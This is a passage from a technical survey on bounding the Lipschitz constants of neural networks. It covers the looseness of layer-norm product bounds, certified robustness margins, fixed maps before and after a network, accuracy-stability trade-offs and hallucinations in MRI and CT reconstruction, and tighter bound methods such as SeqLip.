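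A ReLU layer can do little to align the two directions, because it only keeps or deletes coordinates. Two random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the ReLU keeps only the coordinates where they have the same sign, their inner product rises to about 1/π. So when each matrix has one singular value far larger than the rest, and the top directions are random, every activation layer reduces the achievable slope by a factor of about π. Five matrices have four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is a factor of about π⁴, or roughly 100. Scaman and Virmaux treat this as an ideal case, because trained layers are not independent and their other singular values are rarely negligible.

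Multiplying the weight matrices first and then taking the norm of the result does not give a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has Lipschitz constant 1, but without the ReLUs it becomes x − x = 0, so the product of its matrices has norm 0. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) show in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* that removing the ReLUs from a network with one hidden layer can at most double the constant, but can reduce it by any factor.

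ReLUs that never switch on are another cause. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a network with two neurons:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is zero for every x. The true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is 1000·1000 = 1,000,000. The bound allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which no input can cause.

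Biases affect the Lipschitz constant because they determine where each unit has nonzero slope. Kuang and colleagues sum an even number d of units ReLU(x + b_i) with alternating signs. The input and output weights each have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If all the biases are 1, the units cancel in pairs and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, each pair has slope −1 for x between −1 and 1, and the constant is d/2. With 100 units, the product bound is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 in the first and 50 in the second. Any method that ignores the biases must give both networks the same bound.

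The bound also depends on how the weights represent the function. Because ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t) for every α > 0, dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose there are two hidden units and W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, so that the product bound is 1. Dividing the first unit's incoming weight by 1,000 leaves ‖W₁‖ at 1, because the second unit still has weight 1. Multiplying the first unit's outgoing weight by 1,000 raises ‖W₂‖, and therefore the product bound, to 1,000, although the function is the same. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds, so a large product alone is not evidence that a function is steep.

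### Measured gaps

Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap between the product of layer norms and the true Lipschitz constant on networks small enough to estimate the constant closely. They trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer to fit a random smooth function, then estimated the constant as the largest Jacobian norm over a fine grid of inputs.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Largest slope on the grid |
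| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about 5 times the true Lipschitz constant at four layers and about 1,100 times at ten. The true constant changes much less than the bound between those depths. For AlexNet the product is 3.62 × 10⁷, but the network has too many inputs for a grid search, and Scaman and Virmaux left open how much the product overestimates the true constant.

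Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, track an upper and a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant while training larger networks. The upper estimate is the product bound. The lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs, which cannot exceed the true constant. On MNIST1D, a set of short signals modelled on handwritten digits, the lower estimate grew by a factor of 63 and the upper by 66 in a network with hidden layers of width 256. At width 65,536 the factors were 40 and 10, so the ratio of the upper estimate to the lower shrank fourfold.

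ResNet50, an image classifier with about 50 layers, has an upper estimate on the order of 10²⁷ before it is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two estimates end up about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is much closer to the true Lipschitz constant, at least near the data. They test this on a problem with three classes of points in a square, where they can sample the whole input space. The largest slope among a million sampled points is 144.2, compared with a lower estimate of 135.8 and an upper estimate of 389.1. The steepest slopes lie near the decision boundary, which passes close to training points, so the largest slope at a training point is nearly as steep. On ImageNet, they take the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and mix them to make a million new inputs.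 The Jacobian norms of these mixtures are higher than those of the training images, but by less than a factor of two.

This is good evidence about slopes near the data, but the samples may have missed a steeper region, so a lower estimate can't support a certificate, which needs a number that the slope never exceeds. The product bound follows some of the same trends as the lower estimate. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, both rose until the network was about large enough to fit the training data, and then fell.

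### Random ReLU networks

Geuchen and colleagues study how fast the true Lipschitz constant grows in networks with random weights. Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of width N and one output. Each hidden weight is Gaussian with variance 2/N, and each output weight has variance 1. This variant of a common initialization preserves the expected squared length of a vector from one hidden layer to the next when the biases are zero. With one hidden layer, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is √d up to a fixed factor, with high probability and for any biases. For deeper, sufficiently wide networks, they prove a lower bound of √d/4, but their upper bound grows exponentially with depth.

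*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* closes most of that gap. For very wide networks without biases, the Euclidean constant is √(d·ln(eL)) up to a fixed factor. Depth therefore has little effect, since going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only 1.8. In the ℓ∞ norm, the constant is larger by a factor of √d.

The product bound, by contrast, grows exponentially with depth. Standard random-matrix theory gives a spectral norm of about 2√2 for each square hidden matrix, √2 for the first matrix when N is much larger than d, and √N for the output weights. The product is therefore about √2·(2√2)^{L−1}·√N. For ten hidden layers this is 16,384·√N, while the true constant is a fixed multiple of 1.8·√d.

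Two of the causes above account for the factor of 2√2 that the bound gains with each layer. The matrix stretches a typical vector by only √2, because the vector does not point in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The ReLU then removes about half of the squared length, which cancels the √2.

The theorem requires a width of at least a fixed multiple of dL⁶·ln(eL), which for ten hidden layers is millions of times d, wider than any practical network. The result also applies to networks before training, and Khromov and Singh's measurements show that training can raise the slope many times over. Still, it proves that the product bound can grow exponentially with depth even when the function's Lipschitz constant does not.

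The paper proves the same lower bound for networks with biases. If the biases are drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution with mean zero, its upper bound is a multiple of √d·(√L + √(ln N)), which also does not grow exponentially with depth.

### Training the looseness away

Most researchers have responded to loose product bounds by looking for better ways to analyse a given network. Kuang and colleagues argue that the looseness is a property of the network, and that a suitable architecture and training method can remove much of it.

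The simplest test rescales the hidden units of a ReLU network without changing the function it computes. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 97% test accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78. Searching for the rescaling that minimises the product lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices), gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling therefore achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. The true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so this test compares the bounds only with one another.

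Kuang and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which a network has square weight matrices and no activations, and computes the identity. The product bound is then smallest exactly when it equals the true Lipschitz constant, 1, and in these settings each matrix stretches all directions equally. Because large networks can usually represent nearly the same function in many ways, they suggest that penalizing the product will push training towards representations with tighter bounds. The theorem does not cover networks with activations, for which the evidence is experimental.

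They also replace ReLU with an activation that turns each hidden value t into the pair (cos t, sin t). Its derivative, (−sin t, cos t), has length 1 for every t, so no unit can switch off. Because sin(t + b) = sin b·cos t + cos b·sin t, the weights can replace the biases, which makes cancellation between units visible in the weight norms. The network also learns a scale for each unit during training. The training loss includes a multiple of the product bound, and every 200 steps the algorithm raises this multiple if the bound is above a chosen limit and lowers it if the bound is below.

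Kuang and colleagues trained six kinds of network with hidden width 100 on MNIST, under ten limits between 10 and 100. Four of the six use layers that satisfy the limit by construction, and the other two are trained with a penalty. The table gives the training loss for two of the first four and for both kinds trained with a penalty.

| Limit on the constant | Convex potential layers | Sandwich layers | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
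| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine and sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three strictest. The ReLU network, which relied on the penalty alone, had a lower loss than the Sandwich layers at the three highest limits, but at a limit of 10 its loss was six times that of the cosine and sine network. Despite these differences in loss, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

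The second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 and compressed MNIST images to between 8 and 128 numbers. They compared the results with principal component analysis (PCA), the best possible linear compression. The cosine and sine network's mean squared error on the training images was 12% to 24% lower than PCA's, with similar gains on test images. The other constrained networks did about as well as PCA or worse.

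Kuang and colleagues also tested how loose the bounds were for these autoencoders by searching each one for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. In the cosine and sine networks, the search found ratios between 0.52 and 0.76, while the product bounds were 0.97 to 0.99, so the bounds were at most 1.9 times the true Lipschitz constants. For ReLU networks trained with the same penalty, the bounds were up to four times the ratios found. The search may have missed pairs with larger ratios, in which case the bounds are tighter than these figures suggest.

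In the autoencoder experiment, the limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant applies in a norm that each network learned along with its weights, ‖U⁻¹x‖, rather than in the Euclidean norm. Converting the bound to the Euclidean norm multiplies it by ‖U‖·‖U⁻¹‖, and nothing in the training kept this factor small. PCA has constant 1 in the Euclidean norm, so the experiment compares its reconstruction error with that of the networks, but not its robustness to the same changes in an image.

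All of this evidence comes from MNIST and from networks with a few layers and at most 128 units per hidden layer. The autoencoder results come from a single random seed. At that depth, the product bound is often only a few times too large even without a penalty. Kuang and colleagues did not test their method on networks like ResNet50, where a penalty would have to close a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude.

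## Fixed linear maps before and after a network

In most applications, a network N is one step in a longer calculation. Software rescales an image before the network receives it, or a scanner records measurements of a body from which the network produces a picture. After the network, another matrix may convert the output to physical units or subtract one class score from another. Training does not change these matrices. The composition rule treats each one as another layer and multiplies the bound by its norm. Knowing the matrix often allows a better bound, which also depends on whether a disturbance enters before or after the matrix.

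### Bounds for the whole chain

If ‖x‖ ≤ R, then ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖R, so A sends the ball of radius R into the ball of radius ‖A‖R. The origin bound for N on that second ball gives

‖N(Ax)‖ ≤ ‖N(0)‖ + Lip(N; ‖A‖R)·‖A‖·R,

and the function x ↦ N(Ax) has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lip(N; ‖A‖R)·‖A‖ on the original ball.

The norm of A appears both as a factor and inside the radius, so a map that shrinks its input can lower the bound more than multiplying by its norm alone would. In the earlier example 10·max(0, x − 1), with A = 0.5 and R = 2, the network's inputs stay within radius 1, where its output is constant, so the bound on the slope is 0. The global constant would give a bound of 0.5·10 = 5.

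For a matrix B after the network,

‖B·N(x)‖ ≤ ‖B·N(0)‖ + ‖B‖·Lip(N; R)·R,

and the slope is at most ‖B‖·Lip(N; R). Many fixed maps also add an offset c. The inputs to N then lie in a ball of radius ‖A‖R around c, and N(c) replaces N(0):

‖B·N(Ax + c)‖ ≤ ‖B·N(c)‖ + ‖B‖·L·‖A‖·R,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of N on that ball. The offset cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so it affects the slope only by moving the ball.

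The three-layer network from the section on output size has N(0) = 0.3 and slope at most 8. Suppose A halves every vector, c = (0.5, 0) and R = 1. A forward pass gives N(c) = 2.3, so the output is at most 2.3 + 8·0.5 = 6.3, which it reaches at x = (1, 0). The smallest ball around the origin that contains the shifted ball has radius 1, which gives the weaker bound 0.3 + 8·1 = 8.3.

### Folding a map into the next layer

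The first layer of N computes W₁(Ax + c) + b₁ = (W₁A)x + (W₁c + b₁), so the whole chain is an ordinary network with first weight matrix W₁A and first bias W₁c + b₁. Since ‖W₁A‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖A‖, folding A into the first layer never loosens the product bound and can make it much tighter.

Let W₁ = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and let A = diag(0.1, 1). Their norms are 10 and 1, so the product of the norms is 10. But W₁A is the identity, so using the norm of the product instead reduces the factor from 10 to 1. As in the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, the matrices have their largest scaling factors on different coordinates.

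A fixed matrix B applied after the network can also be merged into the last layer, because B(W_D h + b_D) = (BW_D)h + Bb_D and ‖BW_D‖ ≤ ‖B‖·‖W_D‖. With W_D = diag(10, 1) and B = diag(0.1, 1), merging reduces the factor in the product bound from 10 to 1. A fixed matrix can merge only with an affine layer next to it. If an activation lies between them, the product bound has to use their separate norms.

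*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) folds batch normalisation into the preceding convolution and computes the norm of the merged map by power iteration, using automatic differentiation to obtain each new vector. After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance for each channel. It multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + a small constant) and adds an offset, where γᵢ is a learned scale and σᵢ² is the stored variance. A channel with small values has a small variance, so it gets a large multiplier. Multiplying the separate norms of the two maps can overestimate the merged norm, because the largest multiplier and the convolution's largest stretch may belong to different channels.

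Normalisation that takes its mean and variance from the current input is not a fixed map, and folding does not apply to it. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) bounds it directly. If every value in a group moves by at most r, the mean moves by at most r, so each value's distance from the mean changes by at most 2r. The denominator a, the square root of the variance plus a small constant, changes by at most r. For a value at distance d from the mean and a learned scale of 1, the output therefore changes by at most

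(2r + r·d/a)/(a − r), provided r < a.

With a = d = 2 and r = 0.1, this is 0.16. With a = d = 0.2 and the same r, it is 3. Such a layer can be very steep where its inputs are nearly equal.

### Scaling, rotation and score differences

Image software commonly subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the linear part A of this step is 4 times the identity, and the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is 4 times the constant with respect to the scaled inputs. A guaranteed distance for the scaled input must be divided by 4 to apply to the original image. If no change of length below 0.4 to the scaled input can alter the prediction, then no change of length below 0.4/4 = 0.1 to the original image can alter it.

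The subtracted mean determines which image maps to the origin. With mean 0.5, uniform mid-grey becomes the zero vector, so N(0) is the network's output for mid-grey, and black becomes −2 in every coordinate. The ball of radius 27.7 around mid-grey, which contains all CIFAR-10 images, becomes a ball of radius 110.9 around the origin.

Scaling the input does not make a classifier more or less robust. If the input is multiplied by 4, dividing the first layer's weights by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) makes the same point about an encoder, a network that prepares the input for a classifier. A radius r certified at the output of an encoder with Lipschitz constant L becomes a radius r/L at its input. A larger L gives no advantage, because it has the same effect as multiplying the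 input by L. The paper treats the encoder divided by L as an orthogonal network, though in general it is only 1-Lipschitz.

An orthogonal matrix Q, such as a rotation or a reordering of the coordinates, preserves the Euclidean length of every vector. It maps each ball around the origin onto itself and preserves distances, so x ↦ N(Qx) has the same Lipschitz constant on the ball as N. The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, also preserves length when its definition includes the factor 1/√n, where n is the number of pixels. Many programs omit this factor, and the transform then multiplies lengths by √n, which is 256 for an image of 256 × 256 pixels.

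Only some orthogonal matrices preserve norms other than the Euclidean norm. Reordering coordinates preserves the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but the normalised Fourier transform maps an n-pixel image with value 1 everywhere to a single nonzero coefficient of size √n. This raises the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to √n and leaves the Euclidean norm unchanged.

The most common map after a classifier subtracts one score from another. The difference between scores i and j is (e_i − e_j)·N(x), where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Suppose N has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓp norm, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. As Luo and colleagues show, Hölder's inequality, |u·v| ≤ ‖u‖_q·‖v‖_p, then limits the Lipschitz constant of the difference to

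‖e_i − e_j‖_q·L = (1 + 1)^{1/q}·L = 2^{1/q}·L.

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp. The factor is 1 for ℓ1 inputs, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. It can't be lowered in general. For example, if N(x) = x in the plane with the ℓ2 norm, the scores are the two coordinates and L is 1, but x₁ − x₂ rises fastest along (1, −1), with slope √2.

A change shorter than the margin divided by 2^{1/q}·L therefore cannot alter the predicted class. A later section examines this certificate. Papers write the factor in different ways. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the margin by 2^{1/p}/2, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides it by 2^{(p−1)/p}, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) multiplies it by 2^{(1−p)/p}. All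 three give the same radius, because 1/q = 1 − 1/p.

Folding the score difference into the last weight matrix W_D also tightens the bound. If w_i and w_j are rows of W_D, the difference between their scores uses the single row w_i − w_j. Tsuzuku and colleagues replace √2·‖W_D‖ with ‖w_i − w_j‖ and use this version in their experiments. For the rows (3, 0) and (3, 0.1), √2·‖W_D‖ is about 6, while ‖w_i − w_j‖ is 0.1. The part the two rows share changes both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. A certificate for a network with many classes has to cover the score difference between the predicted class and each of the others.

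### Attacks before and after the map

An attacker who changes the original input by δ changes the network's input by Aδ. If no change to N's input shorter than r alters its prediction, this attack fails whenever ‖Aδ‖ < r. Every δ shorter than r/‖A‖ meets this condition, but longer ones can too. An attacker who acts after A, for instance by tampering with stored features or with the signal from a scanner, can add any vector directly to N's input.

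Suppose A divides two coordinates by standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, so that A = diag(5, 2), and let r = 0.4. The safe changes δ fill an ellipse that extends 0.08 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. The radius r/‖A‖ = 0.08 describes only the largest circle inside it. *ANCER* (2021) certifies such stretched regions using randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. *ANCER* chooses the shape of the noise for each input to maximise the volume of the certified region.

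The difference between the two attackers is greatest when A has a nontrivial null space, meaning that it sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Let P keep the first of two coordinates and set the second to zero, and let N(u) = u₁ + 100u₂. Then N(Px) = x₁, which has slope 1, and changing x₂ has no effect. An attacker who acts after P can change u₂ and exploit a slope of about 100. A bound that uses ‖P‖ = 1 and the norm of N's weights gives about 100 for both attackers. Folding P into N's weights gives the correct value of 1 for the attacker who acts before P, because (1, 100)P = (1, 0).

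*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies this to images by projecting each one onto a subspace with far fewer dimensions before smoothing and classification. The paper finds that attackers can fool ordinary classifiers by changing features that vary little in the data and contribute nothing to accuracy. The projection removes changes along the discarded directions before they reach the classifier.

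On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the certified regions are orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier smoothing methods. But volume exaggerates small differences in radius, since increasing a ball's radius by 1% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³. The projection also makes the classifier give the same label to any two images that differ only in a discarded direction, even if they belong to different classes.

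### Recovering a signal from measurements

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), the physics of the scanner determines the map A. The scanner turns an unknown image x into measurements y = Ax plus noise, and a network N estimates x from y. Noise enters after A, so the slope of N itself determines how much the noise can change the reconstructed image. The null space of A, which protects a classifier, makes reconstruction harder because the measurements contain no information about the part of x that lies in it.

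An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients of the image, and skipping some of them shortens the scan. If the scanner records a quarter of the coefficients of a 256 × 256 image, there are 65,536 unknowns and 16,384 measurements, which leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions. With a normalised Fourier transform, ‖A‖ is 1, which does not indicate how hard it is to recover the image.

Suppose N recovers two images x and x′ to within η each, and their measurements differ by at most ε. If L is the Lipschitz constant of N, the triangle inequality gives

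‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − N(Ax)‖ + ‖N(Ax) − N(Ax′)‖ + ‖N(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ η + Lε + η,

and therefore

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/ε.

For two images at distance 1, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, L is at least (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. Reducing the error η to 0 raises this bound only to 100, while keeping η = 0.1 and reducing the difference between the measurements, ε, to 0.001 raises it to 800. If the measurements are identical, the first inequality becomes ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2η, so any method has an error of at least half the distance between the two images on at least one of them.

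*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves this trade-off between accuracy and stability for every continuous reconstruction method, with or without a network. The paper uses a single number for η and ε, and shows that the slope is this large throughout a small ball of measurements around Ax. Its theorem also covers a method that recovers x well but returns something far from x for a nearby image x′.

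A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent errors either. Let d be a detail, such as a lesion, with small measurements ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ, and suppose that N recovers x + d from A(x + d) to within δ. If N is instead given the measurements of x plus noise of size at most δ, its input differs from A(x + d) by at most 2δ, so its output lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d. With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, the output is within 0.05 of an image that contains a false detail, even if d has length 1. Gottschling and colleagues call this a hallucination by detail transfer.

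They demonstrated the effect in MRI by adding drawings of a thumb and Mickey Mouse to a brain image and training a network to recover the altered image from 20% of its Fourier coefficients. When given measurements of the brain without the drawings, the network added Mickey Mouse, which lay in the null space of A, but not the thumb, which had a large effect on the measurements. In CT, they trained a network on scans from 50 angles and included one image with the word "SIAM" inserted, designed so that the word's measurements were small. The network then added the word to the clean image.

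Both demonstrations use details chosen to be nearly invisible to the scanner, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often real lesions are this hard to detect. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation that is closer to practice, which examined accelerated MRI with Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts.

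Gottschling and colleagues also prove that random noise can trigger such failures with positive probability, because the harmful perturbations fill whole balls. This probability may be tiny for ordinary mean-zero noise. Their theorem guarantees a probability close to 1 only for suitable Gaussian noise, whose mean is small but may not be zero.

### When the scanner loses nothing

The trade-off does not require a null space. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, study problems such as deblurring, where A has at least as many measurements as unknowns and loses no information, but shrinks some directions almost to nothing. If its smallest singular value is τ, a change of length ε/τ in the image can change the measurements by only ε. Putting this pair into the lower bound gives

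L ≥ 1/τ − 2η/ε.

For τ = 0.001, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, L is at least 980. The exact inverse of A has η = 0 on clean data, but it multiplies noise in the worst direction by 1/τ = 1,000. Evangelista and colleagues measure stability by how far the reconstruction error exceeds η per unit of noise, and get the same expression.

This version assumes that N is accurate for every vector, realistic or not. The two signals in the example are 10 apart. If no two real images differ in that way, a network can be accurate on real images without being so steep.

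Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues measured the slopes of six CT reconstruction methods on chest scans in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024). They searched for small changes to the measurements that alter the reconstruction most, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to measurement change over 1,500 attempts. This ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Accuracy is in decibels, and a gain of 10 decibels means that the mean squared error, relative to the image's range, is a tenth as large.

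| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, measurements changed by up to 1% | Largest ratio found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered back projection | 30.37 | 25.18 | 15.03 |
| Total variation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 16.52 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 30.48 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 43.80 |
| Filtered back projection, then a network | 35.47 | 18.39 | 46.71 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 143.39 |

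The first two methods are classical. Filtered back projection is a fixed linear map, and total variation looks for an image that fits the measurements and has few abrupt changes. The other four use trained networks. The most accurate method on clean data is also the steepest, as the trade-off would suggest. However, iRadonMap is both steeper and less accurate than learned gradient descent, so part of its slope does not improve accuracy.

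### Attempts to get both

A common design applies a fixed approximate inverse of A, followed by a network that removes artefacts. One way to make the output agree with the measurements is to restrict the network's correction to the null space of A, a variant described in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024). With the exact pseudo-inverse A⁺ and a network G, the Lipschitz constant of the whole map is at most ‖A⁺‖·√(1 + Lip(G)²), because the correction is perpendicular to the output of A⁺. If A also has full row rank, the result fits the measurements exactly. This does not rule out the false details in the MRI example, since they lie in the null space.

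Gandikota and colleagues found the same weakness in CT. When they changed the measurements by up to 5%, learned primal-dual produced images with an accuracy of only 0.36 decibels, though the images still matched the measurements at about 28 decibels. They also attacked single lung nodules, trying to change whether a classifier judged them malignant. This almost always worked, against the classical methods as well as the networks, because images with different diagnoses can fit nearly the same data.

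Other methods give up some accuracy for stability. Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks on the same images, using measurements with no noise, a little noise or a lot. More noise in training made the networks more stable but less accurate. Evangelista and colleagues propose two remedies for instability in deblurring networks. One trains the network to reproduce the output of a classical regularised method instead of the true image, and the other puts a stabilising step before the network. Both were more stable under noise in their experiments. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022), in *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees*, survey designs that come with proofs, including learned penalties that are convex by construction.

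Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, claim that their method, ACID, is both accurate and stable. ACID reconstructs an image with a network, simplifies it with a classical method that favours sparse images, and simulates the measurements the simplified image would produce. The network then reconstructs a correction from the difference between the simulated and real measurements, and the cycle repeats. In tests with text inserted into CT and MRI images, ACID recovered words that the network alone had blurred or lost, and it withstood attacks that distorted the output of the network alone.

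The analysis behind ACID assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is recovering. Under this assumption, repeated correction shrinks the error that shows up in the measurements. It cannot reduce error in the null space, but the analysis assumes that this error is small because the network is well trained. The lower bound concerns the null-space part of the image, so the tests are evidence that ACID estimates this part well on the images tried, but they do not guarantee that it will do so on others.

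Restricting the images does limit the lower bound on L. If every two images x and x′ in a class satisfy ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≥ α‖x − x′‖ for some α > 0, then the lower bound is at most 1/α for that class. Sparse reconstruction relies on a condition of this kind. Gottschling and colleagues note that their theorems generally do not apply to the method where the condition holds, although some experiments have found sparse methods sensitive to worst-case noise too.

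For a given measurement, Iagaru and colleagues estimate how far apart two images from the class can be while both fit the data to within the noise. The largest such distance over all measurements limits the size of any false detail, provided the method returns only images from the class that fit the data. They also prove that a method whose output varies too little with the noise will transfer some details that are small relative to these distances. Their algorithms don't need the true image for the scan under test, but they need a sample of realistic images, and the estimates converge to the true distances only if that sample covers the class well enough.

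## Tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant and what they cost

The product bound is quick to compute because it needs only one number per layer. Tighter bounds take longer to compute. They use information about several layers together, or about the biases and the set of possible inputs.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and output weights all equal to 1, the gradient at x is the sum of the incoming weight vectors of the units that are on at x. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the weight vectors. There are 8 subsets for three units and about 10³⁰ for 100 units.

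Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the best subset is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their theorem covers the exact global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, for ReLU networks with two weight matrices. It describes the worst case as networks grow, so it does not rule out exact answers for small networks or good approximations for large ones.

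Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d^{1−c} of the constant for a network with d inputs, for any constant c > 0. Any polynomial-time method that always gives a valid upper bound must therefore give one that is far too high for some networks.

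### Letting every unit switch freely

In the Jacobian of a ReLU network, W_D G_{D−1} ⋯ G₁W₁, the input and the biases determine which patterns of zeros and ones appear in the diagonal matrices G_k. Ignoring that restriction gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant:

K = the largest value of ‖W_D G_{D−1} ⋯ G₁W₁‖ over all patterns of zeros and ones.

K is never larger than the product bound. But Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that finding K by trying every pattern takes time exponential in the total number of hidden units. The next few methods therefore compute upper bounds on K.

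SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, handles one activation layer at a time. It writes each weight matrix as W_k = U_kΣ_kV_kᵀ, where U_k and V_k preserve length and Σ_k contains the singular values. It then splits each inner Σ_k into two square roots and gives one to each neighbouring activation layer. The bound is the product, over k = 1 to D − 1, of

the largest value of ‖S_{k+1}V_{k+1}ᵀ G U_kS_k‖ over all patterns G,

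where S_k is Σ_k for the first and last matrices and the square root of Σ_k for the others. Each factor measures how well one activation layer can line up the most stretched directions of the matrices on either side.

An exact search tries 2ⁿ patterns for a layer of n units, which is feasible up to about 20 units. On the small networks from the earlier table of measured gaps, SeqLip lowered the product bound from 33.0 to 21.5 at four layers and from 19,248 to 2,463 at ten. The ten-layer bound was still about 144 times the largest slope found on the grid, which was 17.1.

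For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux replace the exact search with a greedy one, which came within 1% of the exact answer wherever they could check. For AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and got an estimate of 5.45 × 10⁶ instead of 3.62 × 10⁷. Neither shortcut guarantees an upper bound. A greedy search can miss the worst pattern, so the result may fall below the true constant, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

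### Norms of products of consecutive weights

Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet found a bound that needs no search over patterns. Any G with diagonal entries between 0 and 1 equals ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1 and therefore has norm at most 1. With two weight matrices,

W₂GW₁ = ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂ZW₁,

so the constant is at most ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖). With three, expanding both activation layers gives

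¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

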